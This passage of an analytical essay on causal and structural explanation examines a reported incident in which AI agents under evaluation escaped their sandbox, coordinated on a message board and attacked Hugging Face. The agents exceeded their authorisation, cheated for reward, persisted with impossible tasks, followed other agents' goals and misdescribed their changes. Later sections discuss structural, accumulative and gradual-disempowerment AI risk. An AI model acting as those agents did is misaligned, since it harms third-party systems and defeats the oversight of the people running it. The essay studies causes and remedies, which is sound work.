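The evidence on the impossible tasks is suggestive. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. But an unsolved task may be solvable and very hard, and the agents might have sought help with it for that reason. A direct test would repeat the evaluation without the impossible tasks, or let agents get credit for reporting that a task is broken.

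OpenAI's evidence on the reduced safeguards is closer to experimental. The company built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt.

This is strong evidence that the setting mattered, though it does not settle what would have happened in July. If 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of breaking out, about 200 will. If the chance falls 100-fold, the expected number is two, and the chance of at least one break-out is still 86%. One agent can start a message board, and more than 50 were using the main one within a few hours. But the safer setting would presumably also have made other agents less willing to join. Since each agent that joined made others more likely to join, the chance of a large attack might have fallen by much more than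 100-fold.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The lack of this monitoring was therefore a but-for cause of the breach only if someone would have acted on the warning.

The shared service is the clearest case. The agents used it to reach the internet, and it hosted their main message board. Wijk and colleagues think that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the milestones alone. The agents found other ways to communicate, but these seem to have carried only a small share of the messages. Without the service, this attack very likely would not have happened as it did, but it is unknown whether such persistent agents would have found another route.

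The evidence on trained persistence is weaker than it looks. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the persistent model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Interpreting these figures requires knowing what share of all the agents OpenAI launched used each model. If 95% of those also used the persistent model, agents using it were no more likely to join than agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that agents using an unusually large amount of reasoning drove the incident, but those agents had more time to find the board as well as more determination. Separating these explanations would require giving different models the same tasks and budget.

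Heeding the warnings and stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the July attack, which came from new runs after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. Staff would also have had to realise what the messages meant and delay the restart or change the conditions. That seems plausible, but nobody can check it by rerunning a model.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary, published the same day, says "should", which implies that the company ought to have responded earlier. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a stronger claim than either, since an earlier response might still have failed.

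### What the outsiders could investigate

The outside investigators could do little to fill these gaps. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, reading the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI limited their questions to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had responded.

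They also could not run the persistent model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. The transcripts were so long that they had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read much of them. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to both limits and warned that the method would fail badly if models were scheming together.

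Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the same danger. They did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have. It did sometimes describe the agents' conduct too charitably. In one case it summarised an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the agent had described the change misleadingly.

These limits affect the findings about the agents' motives more than those about the size of the group. The rough size is fairly secure because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that sent them, whereas their classification of motives depends much more on the judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

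### The model, the system or both

The transcripts later contradicted an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents had not known they were hacking and were just completing a task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and Wijk and colleagues found similar statements across several runs. The agents rarely stopped because of these limits on their authorization. This supports an explanation based on the model's *dispositions*, or tendencies, such as cheating on a test or persisting when it should give up.

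Others emphasise the organisation around the model, as in the title of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The Next Web, by contrast, considers the most uncomfortable finding to be about training rather than security. OpenAI itself gives both explanations. It names four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. It also blames missing safeguards and a slow response to warnings.

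The 100-fold drop supports a systemic explanation, because the tendency to break out almost disappeared when the surroundings changed. The aftermath of the repairs in early July points to the model instead. OpenAI closed the known route and rebuilt the service, but agents found another route within about a day of the restart. A persistent model can therefore be expected to keep looking for any flaws that remain after the surroundings are repaired.

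But both pieces of evidence come from changes to the surroundings, so neither shows how a less persistent model would have behaved in the same place. The fact that the system was easier to vary doesn't mean it mattered more.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have both since said their models hacked real systems during tests. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one model is the whole explanation. It does not settle the dispute, since the companies may share training methods as well as testing practices.

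The agents' dispositions also depended on what other agents wrote. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. Other agents read about the attack and refused to take part. Someone who watched the first agent only before the message would reach the opposite conclusion about its character from someone who watched it only afterwards.

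The most useful description of such a disposition would be a norm of reaction like Lewontin's, showing how often each model breaks out with each combination of tools, instructions and other agents. If two models broke out at different rates only when agents could talk to one another, there would be no general answer to whether the model or the system causes breakouts.

The choice still matters for remedies. OpenAI plans to isolate its test environments better, monitor the models' reasoning, and train agents to stop safely and to distrust unauthorised instructions. Each measure could have interrupted the sequence in July, but they protect against different future failures. Better isolation helps even if the training fails, and the training may help when an agent works in a customer's system that OpenAI did not build.

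### Reruns and ablations

In late July, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents of this kind, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Under the proposal, companies would log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents across several companies.

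The investigators would need transcripts, interviews with staff and permission to run the same models in similar situations. They would also search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests *ablations*, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see what changes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

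An ablation is a real intervention, so it can provide evidence that no transcript contains. But if causes interact, its results don't show how to divide responsibility among them. Suppose agents break out in 12% of runs if OpenAI trains them both to persist and to collaborate, in 1% if it trains them to do only one of these, and never if it trains them to do neither. Removing either kind of training lowers the rate by 11 points. As with the solvent fumes, the two effects add up to more than the total of 12 points.

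An ablation can also miss a cause, for the same reason that the but-for test fails with two simultaneous fires. If either of two sets of training tasks is enough to teach cheating, researchers have to remove both to see a difference.

Testing every combination of factors solves both problems in principle, but five factors require training 32 versions of the model, and more if researchers train each version several times to allow for chance. Nobody is likely to do that with a leading model because each one costs so much to train. Researchers could use smaller models or test factors in groups, but a smaller model might never be capable enough to break out.

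Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty, because the model's own attempts at tasks supply much of its training data. If agents read one another's notes during training, deleting those episodes afterwards does not show what the model would have done without them, because its later attempts would also have been different. To find out, researchers would have to go back to the point before the notes appeared and repeat the training with the service that carried them closed.

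Rerunning the incident takes fewer resources, but its results are also uncertain. The attack depended on a few discoveries that other agents then copied, so the same conditions might produce a large attack in one rerun and none in another. If a large attack happens in one rerun out of five, there is an 11% chance that ten reruns will pass without one even if a repair has no effect. The researchers would also need copies of the outside services, because a rerun on the real ones could lead to another attack on Hugging Face.

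The experiments are still useful because METR also wants investigators to ask whether a company's planned remedies would work, and they can answer that without isolating a single cause. They could test the old model in the repaired environment, a retrained model in the old environment, and the retrained model in the repaired environment, then compare the results. If the agents still broke out in the repaired environment, OpenAI would know that better isolation was not enough, whatever had caused the original attack. Outside researchers would need OpenAI to unlock the persistent model before they could run this comparison.

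## Societal outcomes that nobody chose

Nobody can rerun a city's housing market or a day on the stock exchange the way OpenAI could rerun the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. For such cases, social scientists often use *structural explanations*, which explain an outcome by the positions people occupy and the constraints they face rather than by the particular acts that led to it. These explanations are most useful when the outcome would have been much the same if other people had made the choices.

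### The grading curve

*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) starts from an example the philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave in 1981. A teacher with 50 students decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A because hers is the best in the class. Her good work does not fully explain her grade, because two such exams would still have earned only one A.

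The curve limits the possible results before anyone takes the exam. There are 3⁵⁰ ways to give 50 students one of three grades, and the curve allows only about one in 230 million of them. Mary got the A rather than Bob because of how they did on their exams, but the curve would have given exactly one student an A however anyone did.

In 1992 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit called explanations of this kind *program explanations*. When boiling water cracks a closed flask, particular molecules hit the spot that gives way, but if those had missed, others would have cracked the glass a moment later. The blog post *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) quotes their definition, under which a program explanation names a condition that ensures the outcome will have causes, "if not the actual causes, then some others". The post gives the example of a drought that precedes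 a forest fire.

Suppose 40 campers each have a 10% chance of starting a fire in a drought and a 0.1% chance in a wet summer. The chance of at least one fire is 98.5% in the drought and 3.9% in the wet summer. If the camper who started this year's fire had stayed at home, the chance in the drought would still have been 98.4%. In Mackie's terms, the drought makes it almost certain that some sufficient set of conditions will be complete.

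Contrary to the post's claim, the drought did cause the fire on Woodward's interventionist account, because a wet summer would have made a fire much less likely. The philosopher Lauren Ross likewise treats social structures as a special kind of cause that works by constraining what can happen. This view seems simpler because it lets investigators test a claim about structure in the same way as any other causal claim.

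### Why Lisa quit her job

Haslanger's main example is a couple, Larry and Lisa, who have the same talent, education and experience and no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and cannot afford decent childcare. Where they live, women earn on average 75% of what men earn. If Larry earns $60,000 and Lisa $45,000, the family keeps $15,000 a year more when Lisa quits than when Larry does, so she quits. Larry's career then advances, and employers learn to expect mothers to leave and keep paying women less.

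Lisa's decision passes the but-for test, since she would have kept her job if she had decided to. But the explanation is robust to replacing Lisa, because another woman in the same position would probably have made the same choice, even with a different upbringing and personality. Haslanger calls such a position a *node* and argues that we should often explain what happens at the node before we ask about the person who occupies it. People who discuss structural explanations easily confuse changing what a person does with replacing that person.

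Haslanger compares this with a dog treat stuffed inside a ball. If the treat ends up in a gully, it is enough to explain that the ball rolled there. Rachel Sterken notes that this explanation is simpler, also covers other treats, and raises better further questions, such as whether to use a different toy. It also shows where to intervene, since the way to get the treat back is to catch the ball.

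The survey *Social structural explanation* describes two ways that social structures can lead a mother, Lisa, to quit her job. They can shape her beliefs, so that she comes to think that mothers belong at home. They can also make quitting sensible whatever she believes, so that even a feminist who dislikes housework would quit. Arguing with Lisa might help in the first case, but in the second she needs affordable childcare or better pay.

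Researchers can test such claims. Martin Andresen and Emily Nix reported in 2022 that women in Norwegian heterosexual couples lose about as much income after adopting a child as after giving birth. This counts against the view that pregnancy and birth explain the loss, but does not separate the effects of unequal pay and beliefs about motherhood.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in the 1970s how a city can become segregated although nobody wants it to. He put dimes and pennies on a chessboard to represent two groups of households, and left some squares empty. In one version, each household wants more than a third of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares to belong to its own group. If too few do, it moves to an empty square where enough do.

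These households could all be content in a mixed city. If dimes and pennies alternate, a household in the middle of the board has four neighbours of its own group out of eight. If two of those four move away, only two of its remaining six neighbours are of its own group. That is exactly a third, so it moves too. Its former neighbours of the same group then have one fewer neighbour like themselves, and its arrival elsewhere can reduce the share for a household of the other group to a third or less. The moves continue until large blocks of each group have formed.

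In the widely used NetLogo version of Schelling's segregation model, households are placed at random, so about 50% of a typical household's neighbours belong to its own group. If each household wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be from its own group, the average rises to around 70%. Different households move to different squares in each run, so the map differs, but the average changes little. The preferences and the freedom to move therefore explain the segregation better than any list of moves. If everyone demands well over 75%, however, hardly anyone can settle, and the city stays mixed while people keep moving.

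Schelling proved that mild preferences are enough to segregate a city, but his proof doesn't show whether they segregated any real one. American governments and lenders deliberately did much to segregate cities. *Social structural explanation* also cites the political scientist Jessica Trounstine, who argues that strict land-use rules keep white neighbourhoods white by making homes there expensive. White residents who want good schools and stable house prices support the rules whether or not they are racially resentful.

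Both explanations predict segregation regardless of which people live in the city, so its persistence as residents change does not favor either one. A change in housing rules could help distinguish them. If a city allows cheaper homes in its expensive districts, Trounstine's account predicts more mixing, while Schelling's model predicts that much of the segregation will return as households move.

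### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one such system at a large hospital, using the records of about 50,000 patients. The system, which did not use race as an input, predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

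The algorithm's predictions of cost were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so at any score they were sicker. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of automatically qualified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

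Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that nobody can understand these scores by looking only at the model. The usual interpretability methods would show that past costs strongly affected the scores, but not why Black patients' costs were low. They say we also need a *socio-structural* explanation, which covers the history of exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in Black communities.

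An obvious objection is that the developers picked a bad proxy and could pick a better one. Smart and Kasirzadeh themselves call the proxy "the root cause". Obermeyer's group worked with the manufacturer on a version of the algorithm that predicted health as well as cost. It reduced one measure of the bias by 84%, and this did not require ending racial inequality first.

The objection is right about the remedy, but the structural explanation is still needed. Cost would have been a reasonable proxy in a country where everyone had equal access to care, so the proxy and the unequal access were both necessary parts of the set that produced the bias. Knowing about the unequal access also helps in choosing the next proxy. A count of recorded illnesses looks better than cost, but a doctor has to see a patient before recording an illness, so the count may still understate the needs of people who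 seldom see one. Blood tests could show whether it does. The new version also leaves the $1,800 gap almost unchanged, except for the patients who now get help.

Smart and Kasirzadeh's contrast between the model and society also leaves out the developers' choice of what the system should predict, which was cost. Methods that rank a model's inputs treat that target as given, so the mistake was outside the model but still within the developers' control.

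### Three explanations of the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares was already down by more than 300 points when it lost about 600 more in five minutes. It regained most of the 600 within the next twenty. Three explanations of the crash have had official or academic support:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
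| **One large sell order** (US regulators' report, 2010) | From 14:32, a fund's program sold 75,000 share-index futures worth $4.1 billion in about 20 minutes, regardless of price. An earlier sale of that size had taken over five hours. | According to the exchange, the fund made under 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and over half of its own sales as prices rose again. |
| **Feedback among high-frequency traders** (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) | In 14 seconds these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. A five-second pause in trading ended the fall. | They had traded in much the same way on the previous three days, without a crash. |
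| **Fake orders** (prosecution of Navinder Sarao, from 2015) | His orders made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders waiting in that market. | He switched off his program at about 14:40, before the steepest fall, and had used such orders on other days. |

Andrei Kirilenko and his colleagues were less critical of high-frequency traders than the table suggests. In an earlier version of their paper, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The traders rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts, far too few to absorb what the fund was selling, so they quickly passed the contracts on to one another.

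This behaviour and the fund's program formed a loop. The program aimed to sell 9% of whatever volume the market had traded in the previous minute, so it sold faster when the traders passed contracts around. If each contract it sold changed hands n times, and others traded 100 contracts a minute for reasons of their own, the program would settle at

9/(1 − 0.09n)

contracts a minute. That makes about 10 if n is 1, about 20 if n is 6, and 90 if n is 10. The five-second pause interrupted the loop, and prices then rose even though the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. This is strong evidence that the order alone was not enough to cause the crash. But it does not show that the crash would have happened without the order.

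Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to *spoofing*, placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. His plea did not establish how the spoofing affected the market that afternoon. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied the full record of orders and considered it highly unlikely that spoofing caused the crash. They agreed with the regulators, who had attributed it to the combination of the sell order and nervous, thin trading that day.

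A structural explanation would also include the tendency of fast electronic markets to fall and recover suddenly, whoever starts the movement. In October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds plunged and recovered within about twelve minutes, and an official inquiry found no single cause. The automatic trading pauses that regulators introduced for shares fit this view, because they work without anyone knowing who is selling or why.

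### Structural risk

Researchers have since applied this kind of explanation to disasters that AI might cause. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to the habit of sorting these risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories draw attention to one agent at the end of the causal chain, such as a careless engineer or a criminal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add *structural risk*, in which changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. They suggest that asking why a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

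The main example is nuclear deterrence. If AI makes hidden submarines and missiles easier to find, a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a reason to strike early in a crisis. Its rival knows this, and so has more reason to strike early too. The fear can grow even if every AI system works as designed and both governments want peace.

The account assumes that each side's precautions alarm the other. It would be much weaker if governments with the new tracking systems did not put their weapons on higher alert, or if one country's restraint calmed its rival. The explanation for competition between companies similarly depends on what happens when one of them holds back. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 9.6%, and it falls to about 8.6% if one of them stops. But it may not fall at all if that company's customers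 and engineers move to the other nine.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cite the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, and trace the disabled emergency braking to pressure on the team to impress a new chief executive. By their own test this is a poor example, because one decision to leave the braking on would probably have prevented the crash. They could reply that other engineers under the same pressure would also have switched it off, just as another woman in Lisa's position would have quit. To support the claim that replacing the engineers would have made no difference, they would need evidence about how engineers at rival companies behaved.

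*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, acknowledges that a category of risks where structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Asking about the structural causes of every risk is probably more useful than sorting some risks into a third, structural category.

### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with an *accumulative* catastrophe. In the second, many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have withstood causes a permanent collapse. The harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, and each makes the others worse. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

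The speed of repair matters as much as the harms themselves. Suppose that disruptions do 10 units of damage a month and society repairs a fraction r of the accumulated damage each month. The damage then settles at 10/r units, which is 20 if society repairs half of it each month, 50 if it repairs a fifth and 100 if it repairs a tenth. If a society collapses at 60 units, a fall in its repair rate from a fifth to a tenth could therefore cause collapse even if the disruptions got no bigger.

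If AI is wearing down resilience, recovery from comparable shocks, such as cyberattacks or market panics, should take longer as the technology spreads. Recovery times that stay the same or fall would be evidence against the hypothesis, at least for those systems. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring and simulations of this kind, but leaves aside the task of finding the critical thresholds and acknowledges that validating such models is a major challenge.

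The paper's scenario does not illustrate the hypothesis very well. In 2040, after years of decline, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and economic collapse, riots and wars follow. Such an attack would be a catastrophe in a healthy society too, so the scenario does not show that the catastrophe depended on the earlier decline. A better scenario would have a small final trigger, like the tree that brought down the ten-line grid.

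Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and was above its pre-pandemic level a year later.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that accounts of gradual AI catastrophe include only feedback that makes things worse. They depict societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas he argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He also expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

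He is right that these accounts contain too little about feedback that limits damage, but Kasirzadeh's scenario does include protests and riots, and the surveillance loop depends on resistance. The disagreement is about whether opposition would slow the decline or speed it up, and none of these authors has measurements that could settle it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that can arise without a collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need citizens' taxes, which gives them a reason to care what citizens want.

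If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people, because they depend less on human work. Companies that keep people in charge lose to competitors that hand control to AI. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes employers depend on machines sooner. A state funded by taxes on AI profits can more easily ignore its citizens. People can lose their influence this way without anyone seizing power or building a deceptive AI.

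Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and stop it. Their answer is that losses in one area weaken people's defences in the others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politics. In a simple version, something outside the loop costs people 10 points of economic influence. Each point lost there costs them a points of political influence, and each political point lost costs them b economic ones. The total economic loss is then

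10/(1 − ab).

If a and b are both 0.5, the loss is about 13 points, and if both are 0.9, it is about 53. But workers who lose their jobs may organise and gain political influence, as Jedlička would expect, in which case a would be negative. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.5, the loss is 8 points. So whether disempowerment reinforces itself depends on the size and sign of a and b, which researchers could try to estimate, for instance from how past layoffs changed voting and legislation.

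Oil states are perhaps the closest existing test of the claim about governments, since they too can get their income from something other than their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy in general. If established democracies mostly survive oil wealth, that counts against the claim, although oil states still need people as soldiers and officials.

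Some early evidence concerns individual users. In a 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked for signs that the system might distort people's beliefs or make value judgements for them. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the problem had become more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations where it was more likely. This supports the idea that people may reward a system that weakens their judgement, but it provides little evidence about whether states and economies will stop responding to people.

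Some versions of the hypothesis are also hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues describe a *relative* disempowerment in which people stay rich while machines make a growing share of economic decisions, so growth and high incomes are no evidence against this version. A fair test would have to measure who decides what the economy produces. If people kept their share of income and of major decisions even after AI systems outperformed them at most jobs, the central mechanism would be wrong. People's current share of income is weak evidence either way, because they still do most of the work.

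*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as nonlinear, but the pathway it describes leaves out feedback. It runs in one direction, from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to live. Blocking one step, for example by guaranteeing incomes, would stop that chain. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people's loss of political influence might later end the guarantee.

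### Do structural accounts fit any outcome?

Some structural explanations rule out particular outcomes, although critics often complain that such explanations can fit whatever happens. The grading curve rules out a second A, and Schelling's model rules out lasting segregation when people are too demanding to settle. The accounts of AI futures are much less definite, because they can explain a collapse by accumulated harms and the absence of one by a more distant threshold. Jedlička's alternative is even less definite, because he expects the future to branch, reverse or jump, which covers nearly every outcome.

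Structural accounts can identify someone able to act, so the complaint that they give nobody anything to do is weaker. Garfinkel's teacher can drop the grading curve, an exchange can pause trading, and the maker of the health-care software could change what the software predicted. Each controlled the constraint, though the person in control is often not the one closest to the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that structural risks usually require many parties to change together, and cite the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

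Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case because it weakens the governments and voters who would have to act. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. The lack of a plan is a good reason to look for one early, while voters still have influence, but it is not evidence that the danger is real.

Calling a harm "structural" does not mean that nobody is to blame, just as having many contributors to a disaster does not clear them all. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reads the word differently. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he writes that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. But an executive whose company cannot safely slow down alone may be excused for keeping pace with its rivals only if she does not also lobby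 against a rule that would slow them all.
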